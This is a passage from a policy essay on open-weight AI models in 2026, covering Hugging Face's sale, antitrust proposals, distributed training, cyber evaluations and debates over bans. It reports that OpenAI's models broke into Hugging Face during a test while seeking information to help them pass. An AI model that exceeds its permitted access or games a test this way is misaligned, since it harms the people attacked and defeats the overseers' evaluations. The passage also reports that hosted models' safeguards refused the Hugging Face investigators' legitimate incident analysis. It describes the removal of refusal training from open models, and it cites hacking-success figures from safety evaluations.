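Developers also need somewhere to publish their weights, and most of them use Hugging Face. On 3 September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying the company for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open, The Next Web reported. Many programs download models from Hugging Face automatically, including the software that runs Muse Spark Open on Apple computers.

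Nvidia has a good reason to keep its promise, since more open models mean more customers for its chips. But many of those models also run on chips from AMD, Apple, Google or Huawei. Nvidia could make its own versions easier to find or faster to load without removing anybody else's. It could also see very early which models were becoming popular, which would be useful because it invests in AI start-ups.

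Political pressure may be a bigger worry. Nvidia needs the Commerce Department's approval to sell advanced chips to China, so officials who wanted a Chinese model removed would have unusual power over the site's owner. Lau and colleagues report that Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November and got his job back 11 days later, after Trump lobbied the board. Their account does not concern Hugging Face, but a company that owes the president a favour may find it harder to refuse his requests.

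Developers could move their models to another site if Nvidia abused its position. Copying a file costs very little compared with training a model, and Meta already offers Muse Spark Open through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well. Alibaba runs a similar site called ModelScope. Developers who moved would lose some convenience, such as familiar links and years of comments on each model, but keep the models. A shared site is therefore much easier to replace than a developer willing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars.

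Mozilla notes that OpenRouter is being acquired too, by the payments company Stripe, which agreed to the deal in August 2026. Stripe makes neither chips nor frontier models, so it has less reason than Nvidia to favour a particular supplier.

### Antitrust protection in return for open weights

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, complains that American companies' open models are voluntary, one-off releases, so developers can't plan around the next one. In October 2026 it suggested giving laboratories antitrust protection for joint work against distillation and other security threats, but only if they published capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once those versions had passed independent risk evaluations.

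The government would spend little, except perhaps on evaluations, and no laboratory would have to take part. Those that did would lose some API sales. They would also make distillation easier, because anyone can query a downloaded model as often as they like without opening an account.

The value of the trade depends heavily on how long OpenAI waits before releasing each model openly. Chinese open models trail the frontier by about four months. If OpenAI released each model a year after launch, it would be about eight months behind the best model users could already download, and few would want it. A four-month delay would help users far more, but OpenAI might still be earning a lot from the models it had to give away.

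OpenAI and Anthropic may well refuse this trade. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) describes a shared position that sets them against researchers and start-ups who want broad access. The two companies may also hope to get the protection without giving anything in return. A 2015 law shielded companies from antitrust liability for sharing information about cyber threats, without requiring any concessions. If Congress did the same for sharing information about distillation, OpenAI and Anthropic would have no reason to accept the trade.

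The risk test could create another loophole, because a laboratory whose models kept failing it might keep its antitrust protection while publishing nothing. To prevent this, the law would have to make the laboratory release a weaker model instead, and somebody would have to decide how weak that model could be.

A dynamist should also be wary of the protection because, like the White House accord's meetings, it would give the leaders a chance to coordinate, perhaps on which customers to refuse. The Manhattan Institute would accept closer ties among the leaders in return for more competition below the frontier. Whether that is a good bargain depends on how narrowly Congress defines the permitted cooperation and whether outsiders can check what the laboratories discuss.

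### A research commons

Konwinski would rather create a research commons than rely on the leading companies at all. This organisation would give scientists from universities and industry access to frontier-scale computing, state-of-the-art models and technical staff. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. In June 2026, he and researchers at a meeting called Open Frontier resolved to create one.

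He compares AI with the early internet. Telephone and computer companies had good reasons to keep their networks closed, but Vint Cerf helped develop protocols that let different networks communicate, and Tim Berners-Lee designed the web so that anyone could build on it. New industries followed that no single company could have planned.

The comparison with protocols is imperfect because a protocol is a set of rules, which can be copied at almost no cost, and a good one can last for decades. A frontier model is expensive to develop and may be out of date within months, so the commons would need money for new models year after year, long after the initial enthusiasm had faded.

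Konwinski accepts that even a well-funded commons could not match the largest laboratories' budgets. In the earlier example of rising training costs, a commons with $1 billion a year could match the previous year's best model for two years before falling further behind. Many scientists could still do useful work with a model 18 months old, though not at the frontier.

His more promising argument is that scarcity may push researchers towards designs and safety methods that richer laboratories overlook. The commons would then contribute a different approach, which can be worth more than another competitor using the same one. Much would depend on who chose the projects. A committee of eminent scientists might reject a researcher like Otto Wichterle and fund a smaller imitation of OpenAI. Several commons with separate budgets would reduce that risk, but each could afford less computing.

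### Public models with public recipes

Some governments and non-profit groups already pay for open models. In September 2025, two public universities in Switzerland and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model that came with its data and training code.

Apertus was also fairly cheap. Training a model takes roughly six calculations for each weight and each token of training text. The larger version has 70 billion weights and learned from 15 trillion tokens:

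6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations

This training run would cost about $9 million on H100 chips at $2 an hour, running at 40% of their peak speed. By the same calculation, the smaller version, with 8 billion weights, would cost about $1 million. These figures leave out salaries and failed experiments. A university could plausibly raise the money to repeat the smaller run with a different method.

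The main weakness is scale. The larger Apertus training run used about a sixteenth of the 10²⁶ calculations at which the FRONTIER Act's reporting duties would begin, and the model was well below the frontier when it came out. Its developers also left out material from websites that had asked AI companies not to use it, which respects the websites' owners but leaves the developers with less data than competitors that ignore such requests.

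American public money has gone to a similar project. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised $152 million over five years to the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle that publishes its training data and code. That is about $30 million a year, less than OpenAI spent on cloud computing each day at its reported 2025 rate.

Public and community projects may do better where companies see no market. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, under a licence meant to keep the recordings with the communities that provided them. A model for one language can be useful without beating Claude at programming. The broadcaster has knowledge that a laboratory in San Francisco lacks, so its project is close to the kind of experiment Hayek's argument favours.

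### The Open-Source AI Leadership Act

Congress has considered a cheaper way to help American open models, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act. Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, sponsored the bill, which reached the House on 27 August 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026).

The bill would direct the Commerce Department to support the adoption of American open models. According to the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans' *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), the department would look for barriers to their use, work with companies and start-ups, and develop policies to help them compete. It would also assess models from foreign adversaries for risks such as censorship, data theft and help with weapons, then publish its findings and a comparison of the foreign and American models' cost, capabilities, performance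 and adoption.

Evans mentions no grants or computing time in the summary, so the bill would probably increase demand for open models more than supply. Higher demand might persuade Meta to publish another model, but it wouldn't pay for one. Only models developed and made available by "U.S. persons" would qualify for support, so Apertus would not, although it is more open than anything Meta has published.

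Global Times' *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* accuses the bill of double standards for promoting American models while publicising the risks of foreign ones. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese Communist Party and has an obvious interest, but the criticism is partly fair. Customers would benefit from a reliable public comparison of open models, but they would have less reason to trust one from a department whose job was to promote some of those models.

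A House subcommittee put the bill on its agenda for 1 September (House Energy and Commerce Democrats, *Markup of 12 Bills, Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade*, 2026) and approved it that day (Dress and Whitford, *US House panel advances bills on AI, supply chains, corporate duty restrictions*, 2026). PolicySoup lists it as still before the full committee. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it and the president signs it first. If it expires, supporters would have to reintroduce it in a Congress with Democratic majorities.

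### Training on computers that are far apart

These proposals all leave training to organisations with large computing clusters. Another approach would let many smaller owners of chips train one model together over the internet.

In ordinary training, thousands of chips work on different pieces of text and combine their corrections to the weights after every step. They need extremely fast connections, so developers put them in the same building or in buildings with special links. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind described a method called DiLoCo that needs far less communication:

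1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for several hundred steps, using its own share of the text.
3. Each site works out how far its weights have moved since the start. This difference is its update.
4. The sites exchange their updates, average them, use the result to adjust the shared model, and begin again.

Suppose a model has 10 billion weights and each site sends its update at 16 bits per weight. The update takes up

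10¹⁰ × 16 ÷ 8 = 2 × 10¹⁰ bytes, or 20 gigabytes

Sending 20 gigabytes over a link that carries one gigabit a second takes 160 seconds. If a training step takes ten seconds and the sites exchange updates after every step, they spend 16 times as long communicating as calculating. If they exchange updates once every 500 steps, they calculate for 5,000 seconds and then communicate for 160, which adds about 3% to the training time.

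Larger models need more time, as the table shows for the same link and the same ten-second steps.

| Weights | Size of update | Sending time | Added to 5,000 seconds of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 20 gigabytes | 160 seconds | 3% |
| 72 billion | 144 gigabytes | 19 minutes | 23% |
| 1 trillion | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 320% |

Developers can shorten these times by compressing the updates, for example by sending only the largest changes and rounding them off. They can also let the sites train alone for longer, but then the copies of the model diverge and averaging them may work less well. In the DeepMind experiment, training across eight groups of chips worked about as well as an ordinary training run with 500 times less communication, but the models were tiny by current standards.

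Prime Intellect, a start-up, used the method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, at sites on three continents. In March 2026, Covenant-72B's developers described its training run as the largest of this kind so far. The model has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, and anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave during training.

By the same formula as before, INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10²² calculations and Covenant-72B about 4.8 × 10²³. Epoch AI's rough estimate for xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, is 5 × 10²⁶, about 1,000 times as many as Covenant-72B. Even Apertus used 13 times as many as Covenant-72B. The record for training over the internet grew about eightfold in the 16 months between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, or nearly fivefold a year. Compute for frontier runs has grown at about the same rate, so there is little sign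 yet that distributed training is catching up, although two runs are hardly enough to establish a trend.

Money and equipment are probably bigger obstacles than slow connections. At the prices used for Apertus, Covenant-72B's computation would cost less than $700,000. A run as large as Grok 4's would cost around $700 million wherever the chips were, and volunteers would have to raise most of that themselves. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so each site would need about 1.15 terabytes to train a model of Covenant-72B's size. That requires a server with eight of the best data-centre chips, far more than a gaming computer has.

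A company with several data centres can also use the method to combine them, so it may help Google at least as much as it helps a group of universities. The universities benefit because they no longer need to put all their chips in one place. A dozen of them with modest clusters could now train a model that none could train alone, if they agreed on what to train.

### What decentralised projects need from a centre

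*When Decentralization Fails*, an essay by Alex Chalmers for the Cosmos Institute, is about such agreements. Chalmers criticises groups, including AI Now, that want to replace corporate AI with small models owned by the communities that use them. He traces their ideas to anarchists such as Pierre-Joseph Proudhon and to later critics of large-scale technology. One of these critics, the priest Ivan Illich, wanted to limit vehicles to 15 miles per hour so that cars would not displace bicycles.

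Chalmers thinks these plans skip the practical questions. Someone has to decide who belongs to a community and stop a vocal minority from running it. Someone also has to pay for shared computers, set technical standards, settle disputes over data and keep richer companies from absorbing the project. He argues that communities can't do this by voluntary agreement, because they lack the money, skills and legal authority. He also borrows Karl Marx's objection to Proudhon that new owners can't decentralise production if the process itself requires centralisation.

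People who had never met trained Covenant-72B together, so distributed training partly answers Marx's objection. But the example supports the rest of Chalmers's argument. A project open to strangers has to reject useless or malicious updates, and Covenant-72B relied on shared software that scored each participant's work. Participants could come and go freely because they had all accepted the same rules.

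He is less convincing about small models. He says their supporters ignore public goods that bigger models might produce, such as AlphaFold. But AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a specialised model far smaller than those behind chatbots. It came from one of the world's richest laboratories, so it is better evidence for the value of expensive research teams than for the value of very large models.

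Chalmers's own proposal draws on Ostrom, whose work on fisheries also influenced Postrel. Ostrom studied why some communities managed shared resources for centuries while others failed. Where the management lasted, the people who used the resource made the rules and noticed violations as they worked. They also had several ways to enforce the rules, in case one failed. Local groups often operated within larger ones, an arrangement she called "nested enterprises". In eastern Spain, farmers' associations divide the water in each canal, while a tribunal that meets every Thursday outside Valencia's cathedral resolves disputes between them.

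He would leave most decisions about how AI is used to bodies with relevant experience. Oncologists who work with a cancer model learn what it gets wrong, so their professional body could set standards for it. An insurer could charge more to doctors who ignored the standards, and a hospital could refuse to buy a system that didn't meet them. Governments would handle the few problems that no profession can solve, such as protecting frontier models' weights from theft and setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities. This resembles Postrel's fifth rule, in which a general framework leaves room for more specific, competing rules.

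Chalmers admits that such bodies, however many there were, would not change who builds frontier models. They would only make a laboratory answer to many customers and professions instead of a single regulator it might capture. This could help open models too, because a hospital that sets its own standards can accept a well-tested copy of Qwen as easily as a product from OpenAI.

Professional bodies can also protect their members from competition. The fishers Ostrom studied wanted the fish to last, but radiologists may be judging a diagnostic model that could replace them. A dynamist could accept Chalmers's plan if several bodies set standards and hospitals could choose among them. If a single medical board could ban a model everywhere, the plan would bring back the need for permission that dynamists want to avoid.

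## Do the dangers of open weights justify restricting them?

One objection to open weights is especially awkward for dynamists, who accept risky experiments because people can correct the ones that fail. A hospital that finds a fault in its copy of Qwen can stop using it, but a criminal who wants to break into the hospital's computers can keep using a model that helps him, even if its developer or the government wants him to stop.

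### Mistakes that nobody can take back

When the government objected to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic could switch it off everywhere, train a better filter and bring it back, because nobody else had the weights. A developer that publishes its weights can't withdraw the model, watch for misuse, ban a user or repair a weak safeguard, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. Users can also remove the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, and then pass on the altered copy.

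For most faults this doesn't matter much. If an open model gives bad advice about cassava, farmers will stop trusting it and somebody may publish a better one. These users want the fault repaired, but a criminal who benefits from a fault doesn't, and the harm falls on his victims. Rosenberg's system of experiments works partly because people who are wrong lose their own money, whereas a developer that publishes a dangerous model may lose very little.

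When models could do great harm, having more independent developers also makes a dangerous release more likely, which counts against dynamism. In the earlier example, fifty people who each had a 5% chance of solving a problem were very likely to solve it between them. Suppose instead that fifty developers each have a model that could do great harm, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. By the same formula, the chance that at least one publishes is about 92%. A single release is enough to spread a dangerous model because everyone can copy it, just as everyone can copy a good idea. Developers who share their test results might make fewer mistakes, or they might all make the same one.

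Once a model with some dangerous ability is public, releasing a second one with the same ability adds little risk. Nearly all of the two million models on Hugging Face add no new dangerous ability, so the difficult decision is whether to allow the first open release at each new level of danger.

### How long defenders have

AISI has tried to measure how soon that release comes for hacking capabilities. In July 2026 it estimated that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. For open models released between January and September 2025, it had found a delay of six to ten months.

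AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, from some that a data analyst might manage to eight that require more than ten years' experience in computer security. GLM-5.2 roughly matched the best closed models of four months earlier on these tasks, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. AISI also told the models to attack a simulated company network, a 32-step job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model seven months older that hadn't been the leader, so the estimated lag looks too short for V4-Pro on this kind of work.

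The estimate has other weaknesses. AISI didn't try to get the best performance from the open models, so the estimate may slightly understate their abilities. The simulated network had no staff watching for intruders, and AISI had fewer network tests than short tasks. The results don't cover biology or show whether open developers can soon repeat the jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Epoch AI's October figure of six to seven months suggests that the gap may not have kept narrowing, although Epoch used different tests.

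AISI and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3 together. On average, K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. In a separate set of 41 tasks on one piece of browser software, K3 never gained full control of its target, while the strongest models did so in about 20. But K3 finished the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting the attack.

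CAISI (2026) calls these results preliminary. It also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure what they could do. A criminal who buys ordinary access to a closed model has to get past those safeguards, and his requests pass through the developer's computers. For him, K3 may already be more useful than a more capable model that keeps refusing.

Open models are also cheap to run. AISI put the cost of one long attempt on the simulated network at about $85 with either of two Claude Opus models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker needs only one success, and at K3's success rate of one in ten, 22 independent attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one. A real company might notice the first few attempts and block the rest, though many small firms have nobody monitoring their networks.

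### Defenders who need the weights

Defenders also need capable models, and sometimes they need ones they control. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the company's staff wanted AI to help them sort through more than 17,000 recorded actions. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first sent the records to leading models through commercial APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

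The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the records never left the company. Hugging Face didn't name the models it had tried first, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Claude Fable.

When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, it didn't know whose AI had attacked it. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack during a test. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), they were looking for information that would help them pass. Keeping the models' weights secret had not prevented the attack, and a Chinese open model had helped to investigate it.

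Hugging Face's experience supports the case for open weights, but less strongly than their supporters might like. The company itself wrote that it was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Closed developers could check who is a genuine defender and relax the safeguards for them, as Anthropic did for its Mythos partners. But then a developer or an official decides who counts as a defender. The attack on Hugging Face spread over a weekend, and a small company facing a similar attack can't wait for somebody to approve its application.

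This kind of access can also disappear. The June export order cut off access to Mythos, and Fortune (2026) noted that defenders were eager to get it back to repair flaws before attackers had anything as good. Nvidia, in its letter defending open models, calls such dependence a "single point of failure". But closed models also have an advantage, because one repair by the developer reaches every customer at once.

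GLM-5.2 was months behind the leading closed models but good enough for the job. Zhipu released it on 16 June, less than a month before the attack, and CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open model at the time. A rule requiring developers to wait three months before publishing their most capable open models would therefore have kept it from Hugging Face, as would a ban on Chinese models. The staff would have had to try an older or weaker open model.

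Nvidia and the other signatories also argue that outsiders find faults in open models that a closed developer might miss or hide. They compare AI with open-source software, which many programmers inspect and repair. AISI agrees in part, because some of its own safety research requires access to weights. But models are harder to inspect than software, in which a programmer can often find the faulty line and publish a correction that most users install. A researcher who finds a dangerous ability in K3 can't remove it from copies whose owners want to keep it, though her findings may help developers build the next model.

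### Howard's argument about central control

In 2023 some safety researchers wanted governments to license the training of frontier models. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who co-founded the teaching organisation fast.ai, argued that licensing would be more dangerous than letting the technology spread. Toner singles him out as someone who takes advanced AI's potential power seriously but fears centralised power more than a misaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people that pursues aims they didn't intend.

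The argument starts from the same premise as the case for restriction:

1. Suppose that future models are powerful enough to do enormous harm.
2. Anyone who can use such a model without limits then has enormous power over everyone who can't.
3. A rule that keeps the weights in a few hands leaves this power in existence and gives it to a few companies and the governments that supervise them.
4. Ambitious people will compete for those positions, and the winners may not be the people who would use them well.

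The more dangerous the models are, the worse it is to let only a few people control them. This should concern a dynamist, because a government or company with that much power could stop others from correcting its mistakes. Restricting weights and releasing them both risk irreversible harm, since a stolen election may be as hard to undo as the release of a model.

Howard's argument is weaker when applied to particular abilities. If a model could help someone make a pandemic virus, giving every citizen a copy would increase the number of people who might start a pandemic without protecting anyone from an oppressive government. Open weights also reduce inequality of power less than the argument requires. OpenAI had the equivalent of well over a million H100 chips at the end of 2025, while a citizen who downloads the same model can run one copy, if she can afford the servers. The argument is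 strongest against a permanent monopoly and much weaker against a delay of a few months before everyone gets the model.

### The letters of July 2026

Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 on 16 July, and reports soon suggested that the Trump administration might ban Chinese models. On 22 July the newly formed Little Tech Association sent letters of protest to Trump, Lutnick and Kratsios. The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* reports that nearly 200 start-ups backed the letters, while the Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* refers to 200 small companies.

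The association asked for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban. According to HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*, the founders wanted strong American open models as well as "continued access" to the open models already available worldwide. One member, Suhail Doshi, predicted that a ban would kill hundreds of companies instantly and force the rest to pay Anthropic. He was probably exaggerating, since some could have moved to American or European open models. But those models were weaker at the time, and every company that moved would have had to retest its product. A White House official called the reports of a ban "baseless speculation".

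Two days later Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that nobody can easily trace or reverse modified versions, but they opposed prohibition. They asked policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They also wanted the law to distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful copying.

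Many of the signatories, including Nvidia, had commercial reasons to sign. Shepard (2026) notes that the letter mentions neither China nor Moonshot, although it came only a week after K3.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not initially sign the letter from Nvidia and its allies, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*. OpenAI added its support within two days, according to Semafor's *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026), and Google, Amazon and SpaceX also signed. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, but Anthropic was not among them. The later signatures make it harder to describe the dispute as closed incumbents against everyone else, though a company risks little by opposing a ban that the White House says it never seriously considered.

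Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a statement published by the company. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that harmless ones were "a public good". He most feared that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression. He thought this danger did not depend on whether the weights were published, because the worst model might be one that the Chinese army kept secret. He was also worried about cyberattacks, biological attacks and models that escape their developers' control. But he thought banning American businesses from using open models would do nothing about these dangers, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be terrorists.

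Amodei proposed three measures instead:

- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling.
- It should also act against industrial-scale distillation, which he said could bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier.
- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to pass safety tests before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

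He also rejected the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while making and distributing a vaccine takes years. This is a good reply to anyone who generalises from the Hugging Face case, because a company can fix a software flaw within hours of discovering it, much faster than people can be protected from a new virus.

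A reporter at Fortune (2026) thought Amodei had subtly undermined the letter while agreeing with much of it. His proposals would also help Anthropic commercially, since fewer chips and less distillation would weaken the Chinese developers that undercut its prices. His security argument could still be right, but this commercial interest is a reason to want evidence from people who don't sell models.

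Some politicians wanted to go further. On 30 July Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, released a letter to Lutnick about American companies' growing reliance on Chinese models (Senator Tom Cotton's office, *Cotton to Lutnick*, 2026). The Pentagon had already barred its agencies and contractors from using DeepSeek. Cotton wanted to extend such bans to more Chinese models and to contractors across the government, while helping American developers of open models.

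The Straits Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that White House officials told American companies on 4 August that their Chinese rivals' open-weight models would be exempt from the new testing framework. The framework is voluntary, so the exemption removed no legal duty, but it was a setback for Amodei, who wanted mandatory tests for both kinds of model.

It also gets the argument from irreversibility backwards, because the government would examine closed models, which a developer can withdraw, but not open ones, which nobody can withdraw. Officials don't need a Chinese developer's consent to examine weights that anyone can download, and CAISI has continued to publish assessments of Chinese models outside the framework. Officials may have left out open models because they thought that Moonshot would never volunteer, or that a test would give them no power over it.

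The dispute over Amodei's proposal continued into August. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Kahn (2026) reports that the investor David Sacks compared it to the state offices that issue American driving licences. Kahn replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. Sacks's objection is reasonable if every developer has to wait for the same test, but much weaker if only the few most capable models need one.

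Two signatories of the White House accord of 29 September, Meta and Nvidia, publish weights, but the accord's promises fit closed models better. Meta can monitor a model during training and watch customers who use its API, but it can't monitor Muse Spark Open when it runs on someone else's computer.

### Buying time

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner takes a position between a ban and unrestricted release. She accepts that AI may soon make it much easier to hack power grids or create biological weapons, and that somebody will probably try, but she rejects the conclusion that governments should keep such models out of most people's hands indefinitely. She is answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, protecting weights from theft and building in safeguards.

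Toner objects that any fixed ability gets cheaper to reproduce. If the cost falls by two-thirds a year, as in the earlier example, an ability that costs $1 billion today will cost about $1.4 million in six years. A government could perhaps watch the few companies that can spend a billion dollars on a model. But to stop everyone who can spend a million or so, it would have to watch a vast number of businesses and rich individuals. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium each year, until officials had to inspect anyone with a large enough plot of land.

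She would rather use the time between when a closed model first shows a dangerous ability and when an open model acquires it, which she calls an "adaptation buffer". Operators of power grids and water systems could use this time to strengthen their security, and software companies could use the best closed models to repair flaws. Against biological attacks, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and invest in vaccines. Much of this needs no AI, and thousands of organisations can do it separately, which should appeal to a dynamist.

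Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Researchers can forecast dangerous abilities earlier, and open developers can wait before releasing a new one. In months, the total time to prepare is

*T* = *F* + *L* + *D*

where *F* is the warning before a closed model acquires the ability, *L* is the time an open developer needs to catch up, and *D* is how long it then waits before publishing. With two months' warning, five months to catch up and a three-month wait, defenders get ten months. If a second developer catches up just as fast and publishes immediately, they get only seven. The least patient developer sets the length of the buffer for everyone, so a wait that binds only some developers may achieve nothing.

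Toner supports "some precautionary friction" before developers release frontier models openly, and calls it a narrow exception to the general value of open models. This friction seems compatible with dynamism as long as it stays narrow. People who want to experiment with the newest open model would have to wait for it, but they could keep using every older one in the meantime.

She admits that the buffer may be too short. AISI's four to seven months is very little time for a hospital to replace its old computers. Acceleration makes this harder, because closed developers may produce several new dangers during the months that defenders need to deal with one. Somebody may also discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

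Toner is less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* is more hopeful. It argues that if closed models stay about six months ahead and do what people want, they could use that time to warn of a dangerous open model and help prepare for it. The second condition is demanding, since the essay itself says that nobody yet knows how to align AI.

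### Tests and staged release

A developer can gain some of this time by releasing a model in stages. It can first give access to a few testers, then sell access through an API, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming has been found. Moonshot did something close to this with K3, apparently without being ordered to. It opened access on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI released their first assessment on 23 July, so if they had found that K3 could take down a national power grid, Moonshot could still have withheld the weights.

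Eleven days is too short for a thorough examination. The testers ran only a few cyber tests on K3, partly because of how Moonshot hosted it. No rule required Moonshot to wait for the results or act on them.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that developers release a model more openly in stages, as rigorous assessment shows that each stage is safe. The paper finds large differences in safety practices between developers and countries, and no common standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model's weights. Without such a standard, a developer in fourth place may decide that its model is safe mainly because it needs the attention that releasing the weights would bring.

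Postrel's rules suggest how to keep such a test from becoming a licensing requirement for every release. The government would publish the dangerous abilities it was testing for and the threshold for each. Testers would have to finish by a deadline, after which the developer could release the weights. The restriction would also lapse once comparable weights were available elsewhere, because by then it would only keep law-abiding people from using them. The evidence so far supports a short wait and this test for the first open release at a new level of danger. But the government should set that level high, because even a one-month wait would have kept GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face's investigators when they needed it.

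### Whom the restrictions would bind

People can propose a restriction out of sincere concern for safety, and it can still protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competition. The table sorts the main proposals by who would bear the burden. Its entries are reasoned guesses, like those in the earlier table of policies.

| Restriction | Who bears most of the cost | Effect on closed leaders |
|---|---|---|
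| Ban on business use of Chinese open models | American start-ups and hosts | less competition |
| Ban for federal agencies and contractors | contractors | less competition for government work |
| Action against distillation | developers trying to catch up | protection from imitators |
| Chip controls | Chinese developers | protection from foreign rivals |
| Wait before publishing capable weights | open developers | a longer lead |
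| Mandatory tests for all capable models | every developer above the threshold | the same duty, perhaps easier to meet |
| Voluntary tests of closed models only | closed developers that take part | a small burden |

A ban on Chinese models would protect incumbents most directly, and Amodei says so. DoorDash, a food-delivery company that signed the July letter, plans to keep sensitive work with an American provider and give routine analysis to much cheaper Chinese open models, according to Fortune (2026). Under a ban, it would have to buy more from American suppliers or find another open model, and suppliers could charge more if they knew this.

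Mandatory tests could amount to a ban on open weights above a certain ability, even if closed models face the same tests. The effect depends on what the testers measure. Suppose they measure how much harm someone could do with each model as its developer releases it. A closed model could pass because its safeguards block dangerous requests, while an equally capable open model would fail because anyone can remove its safeguards.

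The testers could instead measure every model with its safeguards off, as CAISI did with the American models it compared with K3. That would show what might happen if thieves stole a closed developer's weights, which would amount to an unintended open release. The developer of a dangerous closed model could then sell it after proving that both its safeguards and its protection against theft were good enough. An open developer would have to prove that its model lacked the dangerous ability. That would still be the harder task, but for a reason related to the danger. Amodei mentions early-stage training methods that might make it easier.

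The cost of testing also matters, because OpenAI can pay for months of biological testing more easily than a university that wants to publish a model. If the government paid for the tests and exempted models well below the known danger, as Amodei suggests for start-ups and academics, testing would be a much smaller barrier to entry.

None of these rules would bind every developer unless China also adopted them. Amodei accepts that tests would have to be global to be effective, and thinks Beijing might cooperate on biological weapons because a pandemic would threaten China too. An agreement limited to a few biological abilities seems more likely than one on hacking, because governments routinely hack one another.

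### Could anyone enforce a ban?

In *Where the Weight Lies*, published in Lawfare in November 2026, Jennifer Tridgell, Chinmayi Sharma and John Speed Meyers ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty, roughly a country's control over the technology it relies on. The answers depend largely on whether the ban applies to publishing a model, hosting it, using it in business or downloading it.

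The American government could stop Meta from publishing weights, because Meta has offices, employees and bank accounts in the United States. It has no such power over Moonshot, but it could order Amazon and Hugging Face to stop offering K3, and they would almost certainly obey. Large businesses would comply with a ban on using it, since their lawyers and auditors would insist. A small company that ran the model on its own servers would be much harder to catch, because a private copy sends nothing to anyone else.

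Downloads would be even harder to stop. K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, which takes about three and a half hours to download at one gigabit a second. They fit on an ordinary two-terabyte drive, which somebody can mail or carry across a border. Even if every American site removed K3, copies would remain on servers abroad, beyond the reach of a California court.

A ban would therefore take the model away from the people least likely to misuse it. The Open Source Initiative adds that restrictions make foreign models "opaque to us while leaving them available to everyone else". An exemption for researchers would meet part of this objection, but someone would have to decide who counts as a researcher. A ban might also reduce Chinese developers' income from American customers, and so slow work on their next models. But DeepSeek and Moonshot have customers in many other countries, some of whom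 may prefer a model that the US government can't cut off.

The American government can enforce a rule most easily against American developers. If it made Meta wait six months before publishing a dangerous model while Moonshot published an equally capable one immediately, defenders would gain no time, and American start-ups would depend even more on Moonshot.
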